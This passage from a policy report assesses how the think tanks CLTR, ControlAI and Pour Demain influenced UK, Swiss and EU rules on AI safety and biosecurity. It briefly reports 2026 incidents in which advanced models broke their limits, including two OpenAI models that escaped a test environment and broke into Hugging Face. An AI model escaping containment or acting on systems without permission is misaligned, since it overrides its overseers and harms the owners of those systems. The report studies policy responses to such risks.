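Better evidence that the underlying problem is real comes from outside X. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* discusses several incidents from the summer of 2026 in which advanced models broke through their limits and acted against real systems without permission. OpenAI, Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI itself had reported these incidents and could examine their own records, so their accounts avoid many of the doubts about anonymous screenshots. The publicity may have encouraged more people to post their own experiences,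 which would have raised the Observatory's numbers.

### What ministers did in autumn 2026

By then the government had changed. In July, Andy Burnham's new administration disbanded the science and technology department, to which CLTR had addressed some of its earlier proposals, as Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. A reorganisation like this can deprive an insider group of contacts it spent years building. But Narayan, who had been responsible for AI under the previous government, kept that responsibility and now had a seat at the cabinet table.

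On 12 October 2026 Narayan told parliament that the government would establish a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Officials were still planning with AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department how the government should find out what had gone wrong, contain it and help those affected. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the capability was needed because such an incident could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies that governments are set up to handle.

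Narayan also extended a programme that uses AI to find weaknesses in government software. Two pilot projects had found and dealt with 1,352 weaknesses in 18 departments. A taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance would lead the wider work on AI and report directly to the prime minister.

Ministers turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill for new legal powers. The bill was already before the House of Lords and covers essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Narayan said they were considering how it could deal with loss of control, and how organisations could identify and report near misses, incidents that could have caused serious harm but did not. Eight months earlier, Jarvis had pointed only to the existing registers.

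The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says its purpose is to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would set the details later, after consulting industry, through secondary legislation (rules made under an act). Smith (2026) is more critical in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, arguing that the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

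The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The article, published four days later, still described the bill as proposed legislation.

### How far the measures match CLTR's proposals

| CLTR's proposal | Government action, October and November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Power to obtain information from AI companies | New clause, which Smith reads as a broad power to inspect and test |
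| Power to restrict access to a model | Absent from Narayan's statement |
| Duty on AI companies to report serious incidents | Ministers considering how to identify and report near misses |
| Readiness for a major incident | Response plans in development |
| Regular exercises with AI companies | Absent from Narayan's statement |
| National AI security strategy | Absent from Narayan's statement, which announced an AI taskforce and a cyber plan |

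The match is closest on information and incident response, though even there the two sides may have different organisations in mind. CLTR wanted the developers of AI models to report incidents, while Narayan promised to work out the near-miss proposals with "the operators who would need to deliver them". In a bill about essential services, "operators" suggests hospitals and utilities. A hospital that reports an agent misbehaving on its network cannot tell whether the same model misbehaved for other customers.

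The power to restrict access had other supporters in parliament. In May, Miller (2026) reported in *UK Government Proposes Regulatory Changes for AI Systems* that the Labour MP Alex Sobel wanted to amend the same bill so that the technology secretary could shut down dangerous AI systems immediately. Peers called for a similar power in September. Kelly (2026) covered the objection that Britain would also need to reduce its dependence on foreign technology in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. A company that relies on an American model for daily work could suffer badly if ministers switched the model off.

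By the same tests of dates and wording, CLTR's strongest claim to influence is on incident reporting. It was already calling for a British reporting system before February 2025, when AISI was still named the AI Safety Institute. CLTR warned then that the technology department had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents, as IT Pro reported in *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*. It wanted the system to investigate causes, coordinate urgent responses and catch early signs of larger harms, which is close to what Narayan described in 2026. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also compared minor AI incidents to near misses in aviation in their paper on the Observatory, but "near miss" is a standard term in safety work, so the shared wording is weak evidence of influence.

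Others had made similar proposals. The government had commissioned the American research organisation RAND to study loss-of-control emergencies, so officials were already interested in the subject before CLTR published its September report. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) appeared that July. According to the House of Lords Library, RAND's report recommended that governments consider mandatory reporting and that developers prepare ways to contain a system quickly. In August, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed reporting duties and powers to intervene. A written submission on the cyber bill, published by UK Parliament, suggested that regulators flag incidents involving AI so that AISI could look for patterns.

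Events also mattered. In October 2025 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said publicly that his organisation needed to think about AI systems that might evade human control. When Narayan explained the new measures a year later, he referred to the "extraordinary predictions" the public had recently heard from AI companies and their employees. His written statement to parliament does not mention CLTR or the Observatory.

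Ministers would therefore probably have taken some action in autumn 2026 without CLTR. It more likely helped by making the options ready to use. When the pressure came, officials could draw on a worked-out set of powers and a year of incident data, partly paid for by the government. AISI's funding of the Observatory is good evidence that at least one part of government wanted that data, but it does not show that ministers used it.

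### ControlAI's public campaign

The non-profit ControlAI campaigned on the same danger with an outsider strategy. It wants binding rules for the most powerful AI systems and a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that could outperform people at all mental tasks. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties supported its campaign (TechRepublic, *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls*, 2025). Leading supporters included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the former environment minister Zac Goldsmith. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* quotes the campaign's warning that superintelligent AI could be "the most perilous technological development since nuclear weapons". ControlAI urged Keir Starmer, then prime minister, to resist American pressure against strict regulation.

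CLTR had designed its plan to avoid that confrontation with Washington. It gave officials detailed measures they could adopt one at a time, while ControlAI asked politicians to take a public position. ControlAI's support is much easier to see, since anyone can count the politicians who signed. But backbenchers risk little by signing, and their signatures do not oblige ministers to act.

The measures of autumn 2026 are much closer to CLTR's proposals than to ControlAI's. Ministers prepared for incidents and sought more information about AI companies, but Narayan's statement contains no limit on how powerful a model may become. ControlAI's campaign may still have helped CLTR, the insider group, because a minister can present incident reporting as the moderate choice when 100 parliamentarians want much stricter rules. A modest bill could also weaken the campaign by letting ministers say that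 they have dealt with the problem.

The two organisations differ most over what to do about the worst case. CLTR's emergency powers depend on officials having time to notice an incident and somebody still being able to stop it. ControlAI fears a system that nobody could bring back under control, in which case those powers would come too late. The House of Lords Library reported in January 2026 that experts disagreed about when, if ever, AI systems that actively undermine human control would become a significant risk. There is good reason to prefer CLTR's plan, which would also help with smaller accidents, if such systems are far off or developers will learn to control them in time. Someone who expects them soon could support the plan but consider it badly insufficient.

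## Pour Demain in Switzerland

By the summer of 2022, Pour Demain was bringing members of the Swiss parliament together with officials and researchers. *Operations Lead* (2024), a job advert, named AI safety, biosecurity and international cooperation as the organisation's fields and offered places in Berlin, Brussels or Bern. *AI Safety Policy Programme Lead*, an advert that closed in January 2026, sought someone to lead an AI team of four or five staff in Brussels and Switzerland, plus consultants. There is little hierarchy, and whoever is doing the work makes roughly nine in ten decisions.

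Most of that job concerned the EU, including the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. The Swiss part was the 2027 AI summit, and Pour Demain described experience in Swiss policy as valuable but not required. Pour Demain has also worked on biosecurity at the European level, for example on the Centre for Future Generations' *Priorities to uphold European biosecurity in 2025*, a joint briefing by five organisations. Its best documented Swiss projects date from 2022 and 2023.

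### How Swiss lawmaking shapes the work

Members of the Swiss parliament serve part-time. Most keep another job and come to Bern for four regular sessions a year, each about three weeks long. They have few staff to research technical subjects, so a short, reliable analysis is more useful to them than to a minister with a department. A think tank can more easily meet several of them at once by holding an event during a session.

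Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, consists of seven ministers from the largest parties who take decisions together, and elections rarely change which parties govern. A think tank can therefore keep its contacts for years, whereas CLTR saw a new British government disband the science and technology department. But no single Swiss minister can push through a bold proposal. An idea needs supporters in several parties, which favours modest measures and groups that no party regards as an opponent.

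Before a major bill goes to parliament, the government publishes a draft, and anyone may comment on it, even without an invitation. Swissinfo's *Switzerland launches consultation process for EU treaty* (2025) describes a very large consultation, on a treaty package with the EU that required three new federal laws and changes to 32 others. Political parties, cantons (the Swiss states), municipalities and other interested groups had until the end of October 2025 to respond, and the government expected to send the bill to parliament early in 2026. A small group can easily take part, but its comments arrive alongside those of the cantons and trade associations.

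Opponents of a law that parliament has passed can force a popular vote on it by collecting 50,000 signatures in 100 days. Swissinfo called a referendum on the EU package, in 2027 or later, a near certainty. Officials therefore have good reason to listen to organisations that could force such a vote and perhaps win it. Unlike a business federation, a think tank with a handful of staff can't threaten a referendum, so it has to rely on knowing more than others about its subject.

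Because Switzerland is outside the EU, it can also choose to copy, adapt or ignore a new EU law. A Swiss law would make the most difference where the AI Act does not apply, for instance to systems that Swiss authorities and hospitals use only within Switzerland.

### The 2022 proposal to monitor AI

During the 2022 summer session, Pour Demain and the think tank Reatch held a workshop for members of the National Council (the larger chamber of parliament), civil servants, researchers and business representatives. Reatch took part through its Franxini Project, which tries to improve understanding between scientists and politicians. Pour Demain and Reatch's white paper *Monitoring artificial intelligence* is based on the workshop discussion. Weblaw lists David Marti and Luca Schaufelberger as its authors.

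Pour Demain and Reatch complained that the government knew too little about AI in Switzerland. Nobody could tell, for example, how often AI systems made mistakes in the power supply or in assessing job applications. The federal government kept a list of the AI systems in its own offices, but most Swiss AI was elsewhere. The two groups wanted the government to find out which systems might cause harm, where people were dealing with AI without realising it, and which sectors were missing out on useful applications. The last question probably made the plan more attractive to members who cared more about growth than about risk.

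They proposed to start with two pilot projects. One would look at a single use of AI in a single kind of critical infrastructure. Their example was image recognition in hospitals, and it would work roughly like this:

1. The Federal Office of Public Health or the conference of cantonal health directors commissions the project and sets the questions.
2. A team in the administration, or a university group with the right expertise, samples hospitals to see how common the software is.
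3. The team uses existing material where it can, such as patents, scientific publications and hospitals' own announcements, and otherwise surveys the hospitals.
4. Depending on the result, it investigates the same software further or moves on to another application.
5. An outside evaluator judges whether the project succeeded.

The purpose of the other pilot, which Pour Demain and Reatch called "meta-monitoring", was to decide what else to monitor. Researchers would agree on criteria and use them to rank subjects such as self-driving cars, surveillance systems, social media and weapons, with special attention to neglected ones. Pour Demain and Reatch noted, for example, that AI at energy suppliers hardly featured in public debate. The researchers would also test methods, from surveys of IT managers to automated web searches.

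In both cases the administration was to stay in charge, so that the results would address politicians' questions and officials would learn about AI themselves. But if no office would commission the meta-monitoring, a university, a consultancy or a non-profit such as Pour Demain could start it and try to win officials over with the results.

Under the plan, the government would have learned little about extreme risks. Monitors would have studied products on the market, with no more access to a company's information than an ordinary customer has. They could have counted the hospitals that use a certain kind of software, but not established whether an advanced model could help someone make a dangerous virus, since the developer holds much of the evidence on that. CLTR later asked for a legal power to obtain such information in Britain.

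Pour Demain and Reatch addressed several objections, including that the state should not single out one technology because officials who watch only AI may miss something important elsewhere. They replied that specialised monitoring gives better results and does not stop anyone from watching other technologies. Because Switzerland had no clear legal definition of AI, they suggested borrowing the EU's or the OECD's. They thought existing law allowed the pilots, though a permanent system might need new legislation. They called the additional resources "manageable", which was vaguer than CLTR's costed proposals.

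It is unclear whether any federal office commissioned either pilot. Members of the National Council submitted the first motions on AI monitoring in the first half of 2022, before the white paper came out. Marti and Schaufelberger made the case again that November in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, a leading Swiss newspaper.

The closest later step is an October 2026 report, for which the Swiss Federal Office of Communications asked all federal agencies about their current and planned measures on AI in sectors such as energy and health. Pour Demain and Reatch had instead wanted data on the AI systems that hospitals and power companies use. There is little reason to credit the 2022 workshop for the report, since the office produced it as part of the work that followed the government's 2025 decision on AI regulation.

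Politicians and officials who help shape a proposal in a workshop are more likely to defend it, which is a good reason to invite them. But their involvement also makes it difficult to credit the think tank with an idea they later adopt, because the idea may have been theirs.

### The 2023 study of energy and health

A year later Pour Demain gathered some of the missing information itself. Tobias Häberli, Marti, Nicolas Zahn and Patrick Stadler interviewed experts from 38 Swiss organisations in the energy and healthcare sectors about their use of AI. These sectors were the white paper's main examples of critical infrastructure.

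Pour Demain's *Navigating the AI Landscape in Switzerland* predicts that the healthcare and energy sectors will adopt AI rapidly in the coming years. In healthcare, the hope was for better, more personal treatment and lighter workloads for staff. In energy, it was for more reliable production and distribution and a more resilient grid.

The experts were less sure who would be liable if an automated decision caused harm. If a hospital's software overlooks a tumour, for example, the doctor who trusted it, the hospital that bought it or the company that made it could be liable. They also worried about how to keep AI systems fair, secure and under control, and about the lack of evaluation schemes and certificates like those both sectors have for other technologies. A hospital can buy a conventional device already tested against a recognised standard, but it would have to check many AI systems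 itself or trust the seller.

The gap in certification matters most for policy, because a government can act on it. It also fits the earlier white paper, in which Pour Demain and Reatch presented monitoring as a basis for conformity tests and quality labels. Certificates would not settle liability, though, which is a matter for lawmakers and courts.

Interviews work well for finding out what worries the people who buy and run these systems, but they don't reliably measure how often the systems fail, since the experts may not know. Thirty-eight organisations are a respectable number for two sectors in a small country, but those that agree to talk about AI are probably more interested in it than the rest. The study therefore could not answer the question in the white paper about error rates in the power supply.

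Both projects dealt more with emerging risk than with existential risk, since a faulty scan harms one patient and even a long power cut in Switzerland would fall short of a global catastrophe. This can still be a sensible place to start for a group with an insider strategy, because members of parliament and officials are familiar with hospital software and can judge from such work whether the group is reliable. Pour Demain lists "advancing AI safety in critical infrastructure" among its achievements in its advert for an AI lead, but doesn't name a rule or decision that changed as a result.

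### Switzerland's choice of a light AI law

On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and to change Swiss law where the convention requires it, according to its *AI regulation* (2025). The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, is separate from the EU. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, was due to sign the convention in Strasbourg on 27 March, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

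The convention commits states to protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is involved, but leaves them much freedom in how they do so. The law firm Homburger notes in *Swiss AI Regulation* that the convention contains no specific bans and only requires states to assess whether they need any. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans some uses outright, such as the social scoring of citizens.

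Ministers wanted to keep Switzerland attractive to AI companies while protecting fundamental rights, including economic freedom. They chose general rules only for subjects that affect those rights, such as data protection. They plan to make other changes in the laws for each sector and to cover part of the rest through voluntary industry commitments.

Swissinfo's *Can Switzerland steer a safe course to AI innovation?* (2025) reported that business associations were delighted with the plan. AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group, called it a step in the right direction but timid. The lawyer Gabriel Meier objected to making many small amendments. He argued that Switzerland should instead pass one law for all sectors, closely modelled on the AI Act, because Swiss exporters must follow the EU's rules anyway. His argument is strong for companies that sell abroad, but weaker for Swiss firms and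 cantonal offices with no business in the EU, which would take on duties they could otherwise avoid.

By late 2026 the government had not published a draft bill for comment. It had planned to open the consultation by the end of the year, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI*, but in October it changed the date to spring 2027. The justice ministry is drafting the bill with the Swiss Federal Office of Communications and the foreign ministry. The office says the bill will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment.

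The voluntary part has moved faster. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) describes a toolkit for associations and companies to write their own codes of conduct. But in September the same magazine reported that the federal administration had dropped two of its planned AI measures because it had only two million francs for them.

Little in this programme is aimed at extreme risks. A duty to assess risks could cover loss of control or AI assistance with biological weapons, but the announced subjects mostly concern how AI systems treat individuals. A Swiss group worried about the most powerful models could use the consultation to ask for more on extreme risks, or it could turn to the EU, which already has rules for the developers of those models.

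Marti explained the convention's origin and content in the law journal *Jusletter IT* in July 2024, seven months before the Federal Council's decision. The article shows that Pour Demain knows the convention well, but its influence is harder to show, because many others were advising the government by then and the case for a light law came mainly from business. The consultation should provide better evidence of influence, because the government publishes the responses. Anyone will be able to compare Pour Demain's requests with the changes between the draft and the final bill, and to see who else asked for the same thing.

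### The Geneva summit of 2027

Governments have met at a series of AI summits since 2023, and Switzerland will host the fifth. It will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is the government's summit delegate. The summit's two priorities are prosperity for everyone through AI and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the government expects to spend nearly six million francs, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). Sponsors are to have no influence.

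It is still undecided how much attention the Geneva AI summit will give to severe risks. When Rösti announced the dates in July 2026, he wanted the summit to address the participation of developing countries and to connect rules more closely with science and practice. He named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats, but not loss of control, as reported in La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

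National Council members from all parliamentary groups want a different emphasis, with global AI risks at the centre of the summit, Schurter reported in early October in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (2026). Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 colleagues went further with a motion for Switzerland to use the summit to start work on a binding international agreement to control severe risks from the most capable AI. The Federal Council shared part of the concern but opposed the motion, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). The motion would still bind the government if both chambers of parliament adopted it, which they can do against the government's advice.

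Pour Demain has been less specific in public. In its advert for an AI lead, it wrote of "positioning Switzerland as a valuable player in global AI governance", an aim that leaves open what governments should agree in Geneva. There is no good reason to credit Pour Demain with De Ventura's much more definite demand.

Hosting matters to a national group because the host chooses the summit's themes and many of its speakers, and its diplomats usually write the first draft of a joint statement. In Switzerland, some of the officials working on the summit also work on domestic AI policy. Thomas Schneider, vice-director of the communications office, helped lead a preparatory workshop in Zurich on 1 April 2026 with Markus Reubi, who runs the summit project at the foreign ministry. Schneider's office is also helping to draft the AI bill. A think tank that has dealt with that office over Swiss rules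 for years can now raise questions there that would normally require contacts in many capitals.

Swiss organisations can take part in preparations for the Geneva 2027 AI Summit in several ways. Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026) reported that about 40 people from government, business, universities and civil society attended the Zurich workshop, which the government had asked the foundation ICT4Peace to organise. ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) combined the results with contributions from the wider community, in time for a meeting with officials in Bern on 13 April. Groups can also apply to hold an official "Road to Geneva" event. C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) announced one for 10 November, a conference on how countries such as Switzerland can depend less on American and Chinese AI.

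Pour Demain has plenty of competition. ICT4Peace got involved in the preparations early, and the Simon Institute, also Swiss, specialises in international institutions. Universities and companies have their own priorities, and the organisers cannot put all of them first.

The host can put a subject on the agenda, but it cannot make other governments agree. At the 2025 summit in Paris, the American vice-president JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain did not sign the final declaration. A Swiss text with heavy demands on AI developers could lose the support of the countries where most of them are based, while one that every government can sign may change very little.

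Swiss consultations normally last at least three months, so one that opens in spring 2027 could still be running when delegates arrive in Geneva. Pour Demain's small team would then have to comment on a national bill and prepare for an international summit in the same few months, while continuing its work in Brussels.

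## Joint work in Brussels on AI and biotechnology rules

Pour Demain does most of its AI work in Brussels because EU rules reach far beyond the EU. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *What to take away from the European law on artificial intelligence* explains that the AI Act covers any company that sells its AI system in the EU, has users there or produces output used there, wherever the company is based. A Zurich company whose software ranks job applicants for a firm in Munich therefore falls under the act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, consults widely on such rules, and a Swiss organisation with staff in Brussels can respond like any other.

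Pour Demain also hired Jimmy Farrell, its EU AI policy co-lead, who had worked on the AI Act in the secretariat of the European Parliament's internal market committee, according to Tech Policy Press' biography, *Jimmy Farrell*. He is also a member of an OECD expert group on AI incidents, according to the OECD's biography of the same name.

### How experts wrote the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, its term for severe risks on a large scale. It leaves most of the detail to technical standards, which private standards bodies may need three years to write. Until the standards are ready, developers can follow the Code of Practice. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign must still meet the act's duties and show in another way that it complies.

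Torchio and Goodgeri (2025) analysed how the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was drafted in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a paper for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre. They point out that no EU law regulates how to write such a code, which left much to the Commission's discretion. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to lead four working groups (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). Thirteen experts wrote the text with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

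In each round, the experts published a draft, participants answered a survey and discussed the text in the working groups, and the experts revised it. The pace was hard on small organisations. According to the European Commission's timetable, the second draft came out on 19 December 2024 and the working groups met in the week of 13 January, which left less than four weeks over Christmas to study the text. In the next round, only working group members and plenary observers could send written comments, which were due by 30 March 2025, according to the chairs' opening statement in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Everyone else could read the draft on a website.

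The treatment of systemic risks changed in every version:

| Version | Treatment of systemic risks |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | One list of six risks |
| December 2024 | Two tiers: "systemic risks", such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, and "additional risks for consideration", such as threats to infrastructure and fundamental rights |
| March 2025 | Two tiers, with weaker wording for the second: "other types of risks for potential consideration" |
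| July 2025 | No tiers, but developers must check whether further risks, such as major accidents, are systemic |

### What the safety chapter requires

The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every signatory that develops general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The Centre for Future Generations considers this threshold imperfect but the best available, and notes that an American executive order had set its threshold ten times higher.

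Suppose a developer plans to release a model that might help someone make a dangerous virus. According to the summary in ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, the company first needs a general framework for managing such risks. It then tests what the model can do and decides, before release, whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company has to add protections, such as making the model refuse certain requests. The company also sends the AI Office a report on the model, keeps watching for problems after release, and reports serious incidents within fixed deadlines.

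Outside evaluators must also assess new models, and they must have free access to the most capable versions. Torchio and Goodgeri note an exemption for models that are "similarly safe" to ones that already comply. They expect few companies to use it, because developers like to present each new model as a clear advance on the last.

Torchio and Goodgeri's main criticism is that a developer has to share its full report only when it releases the model, so the AI Office may learn about a dangerous ability too late to do much about it. The Code also barely covers models that a company is still testing or uses only internally. They want the Code's next review, due by 2027, to add interim reports before release.

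### Industry's objections and the replies

Meta called the Code's second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. In their submissions, companies said that reporting every six months on whether their safety measures were adequate would take engineers away from safety work. They also argued that the AI Act allows developers to test models themselves, so the Code should make outside evaluation voluntary.

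Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported that twelve European digital associations found the third draft "encouraging" but still insufficient. They thought it demanded too much reporting. In *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025), they said that many European products are built on general-purpose models, so Europe could lose growth and scientific progress if companies were slower to develop or offer them.

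The think tank interface acknowledged the objection that there were few qualified outside evaluators. It proposed making outside assessment the rule, but exempting developers that could not find an evaluator within four weeks. It argued that guaranteed demand would draw new evaluation companies into the market and bring prices down, above all for smaller developers. The argument is plausible, but it depends on evaluators appearing faster than new models do.

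Civil society groups, by contrast, objected that the third draft was too weak. In a joint letter to the Commission's vice-president for technology, they protested that it had moved fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent into a voluntary appendix (5Rights Foundation (2025), *Civil society's urgent warning*). The MEPs who had steered the AI Act through Parliament made a similar complaint, and Reporters Without Borders left the talks because it thought industry had too much influence (De La Feld (2025), in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*).

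The final version dropped the two tiers, as the rights groups had asked, and kept outside evaluation against industry's wishes. But it also dropped the adequacy assessments, as industry had asked, and the protection of whistleblowers. Removing the tiers may make less difference than it seems, because developers must deal with the risks on a fixed list but have to address discrimination or harm to mental health only if they themselves judge the risk to be systemic.

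Observers disagree about how fair the process was. Chatham House praised it as transparent and inclusive, and as a model for future decisions about AI. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) objected in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end. Torchio and Goodgeri partly agree. They think the Commission handled most of the process well, but they report that experts in the working groups received much less information from around the time of the third draft, when the experts were settling the most disputed points.

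### Pour Demain's part in the Code

In its advert for an AI lead, Pour Demain writes that its work "contributed to substantial inputs" to the Code and that it coordinated among civil society organisations. It does not name any clause it proposed or the organisations it brought together. About 1,000 participants were involved and several groups made the same demands, so any one sentence in the Code would be hard to trace to Pour Demain.

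In *Internal Security Strategy Consultation Feedback*, a joint response to a Commission consultation, Acevedo-Rocha, Bächler, Bratlie and colleagues (2025) asked for mandatory outside assessment of whether AI models with systemic risk could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Laurent Bächler leads Pour Demain's biosecurity programme. The final Code largely meets that demand for developers that sign it. However, earlier drafts already included outside evaluation, so supporters such as Pour Demain and interface were defending a measure that companies wanted to weaken. If they helped to preserve it, their influence is even harder to trace than if they had introduced a new idea.

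Torchio and Goodgeri also thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, for contributing to their brief. The two specialist groups knew the safety questions, and the European Policy Centre could present these to a wider Brussels audience as part of a general assessment of the Code.

A group that cared only about extreme risks could have accepted the two tiers, because the upper one included loss of human oversight. By opposing the tiers, Torchio and Goodgeri sided with the rights groups, whose support is useful for anyone who wants the rules enforced. But this also meant a longer list of demands, including stronger copyright rules and the addition of discrimination to the list of systemic risks. An official who takes up only one or two of the brief's many recommendations may well choose copyright over reports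 on unreleased models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Most Western developers supported the Code once it was final, and by September 2025 only one of the largest companies had refused to sign. The AI Office had promised signatories a year of leniency. That year ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. It can now inspect a model, restrict access to it in the EU, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models already on the market when the rules began to apply in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (WITNESS, *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*).

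The new powers arrived just after an incident during model testing, the stage where the Code was weakest and for which Torchio and Goodgeri had wanted stronger rules. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, one of the parliamentarians behind the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

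The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, December). Asking for documents is the mildest of its powers. It will learn much more about a company's safety work if it also inspects models itself, which takes specialists. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff that summer (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Britain's AISI had about 250 employees in 2025, although that figure covers the whole institute.

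The Centre for Future Generations had warned that the AI Act could become a "paper tiger" for lack of enforcement capacity, and Torchio and Goodgeri asked the AI Office to recruit more technical experts. Pour Demain lists supporting the office's capacity among its AI lead's tasks. Such support is a good use of a small group's time because even a well-written rule achieves little if nobody can check whether companies follow it.

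Gao reports that anyone, including outside groups, can now formally complain to the AI Office about a suspected violation. People who work with AI developers can also use a confidential channel. This partly makes up for the experts' removal of whistleblower protection from the Code, but it doesn't by itself stop an employer from punishing someone who reports a problem.

### The joint biosecurity briefing

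Pour Demain's cooperation with other groups is much easier to trace on biosecurity. In 2025 it published a briefing on European priorities with Pandemic Action Network, RAND Europe, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) and the Centre for Future Generations.

The five organisations' main concern was made-to-order DNA. A careful supplier compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. More than 40 companies do this under the rules of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body. But membership is voluntary, and rejected customers can try a company that does not screen. Screening can also miss customers who buy a pathogen's DNA in fragments, which are usually unregulated, or who use AI tools to design a version that the software does not recognise.

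The partners wanted EU oversight of screening and a permanent expert group in the Commission to follow new biological risks. They asked the EU to make its research funding conditional on biosecurity standards and to update its 2019 guidelines on research that people could misuse. They also wanted developers of specialised biological AI tools to assess their tools' risks, because the AI Act does not require them to. A model trained only on proteins or genomes can be risky without being general-purpose, so there was a gap between the EU's AI rules and its biotechnology rules.

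Each partner had a different strength:

- The Centre for Future Generations published the briefing and supplied both of its listed contributors, Ashley Noriega and Faouzi Braza. It is large for this field, with the equivalent of 35 full-time staff in 2025 according to the Centre for Future Generations' *CFG Annual Report 2025*, and also works on AI, brain technology and climate intervention.
- IBBIS, which is based in Switzerland, develops screening software and international standards, so it knew what suppliers could realistically do.
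- RAND Europe belongs to a large research organisation whose work on synthetic pandemics the briefing quotes on how cheap and easy biotechnology is becoming.
- Pandemic Action Network campaigns for pandemic preparedness and gave the text a constituency beyond specialists in engineered viruses.
- Pour Demain had made its own case in *Biotech: Make it safe to maximize progress* in October 2024. The briefing cites that paper for its recommendation on research funding.

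Five names on one proposal make it harder for an official to dismiss it as one group's preoccupation, and save the official from comparing five separate papers. The drawback is that the proposal is vague. The briefing recommends that the EU "advance oversight" of screening, which could mean anything from a law with penalties to new guidelines. It does not specify which sequences suppliers should check for, who would inspect the suppliers or what it would cost.

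The response to the internal security consultation went further. Its 16 signatories included staff from all five organisations, as well as Cassidy Nelson, by then CLTR's head of biosecurity policy, and members of groups in Norway and Spain. Acevedo-Rocha and colleagues wanted every company that sells synthetic DNA in the EU to check its orders. They also asked for common standards for checking customers, and for procedures for reporting suspicious orders, with a role for Europol, the EU's police agency.

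The longer list of signatories included James Diggans, who chairs the gene synthesis consortium, and two employees of Ribbon Bio, an Austrian DNA company. Industry signatories need not weaken the text, because companies that already screen have a good commercial reason to want a legal duty. They pay for checks that less careful competitors can skip, and a law would make everyone pay. The usual objection that safety rules put European companies at a disadvantage is therefore weaker here than it was for AI models, at least within the EU. It still has some force for exports, because a customer outside Europe could order from a supplier in a country with no such law.

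The groups have also written separately where their expertise differed. In complementary responses on medical defences, the Centre for Future Generations covered detection and manufacturing, and Pour Demain and others covered technologies that suppress the spread of any pathogen.

### From the Paris summit to the European Parliament

Pour Demain had also raised the subject with governments outside the EU. During the February 2025 AI summit in Paris, it hosted an event on AI and the life sciences with the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health. According to IBBIS's report on the event, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, Tom Inglesby, the head of the American university's health security centre, led a discussion on preventing biological disasters. The panel included people from the EU's AI Office and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers.

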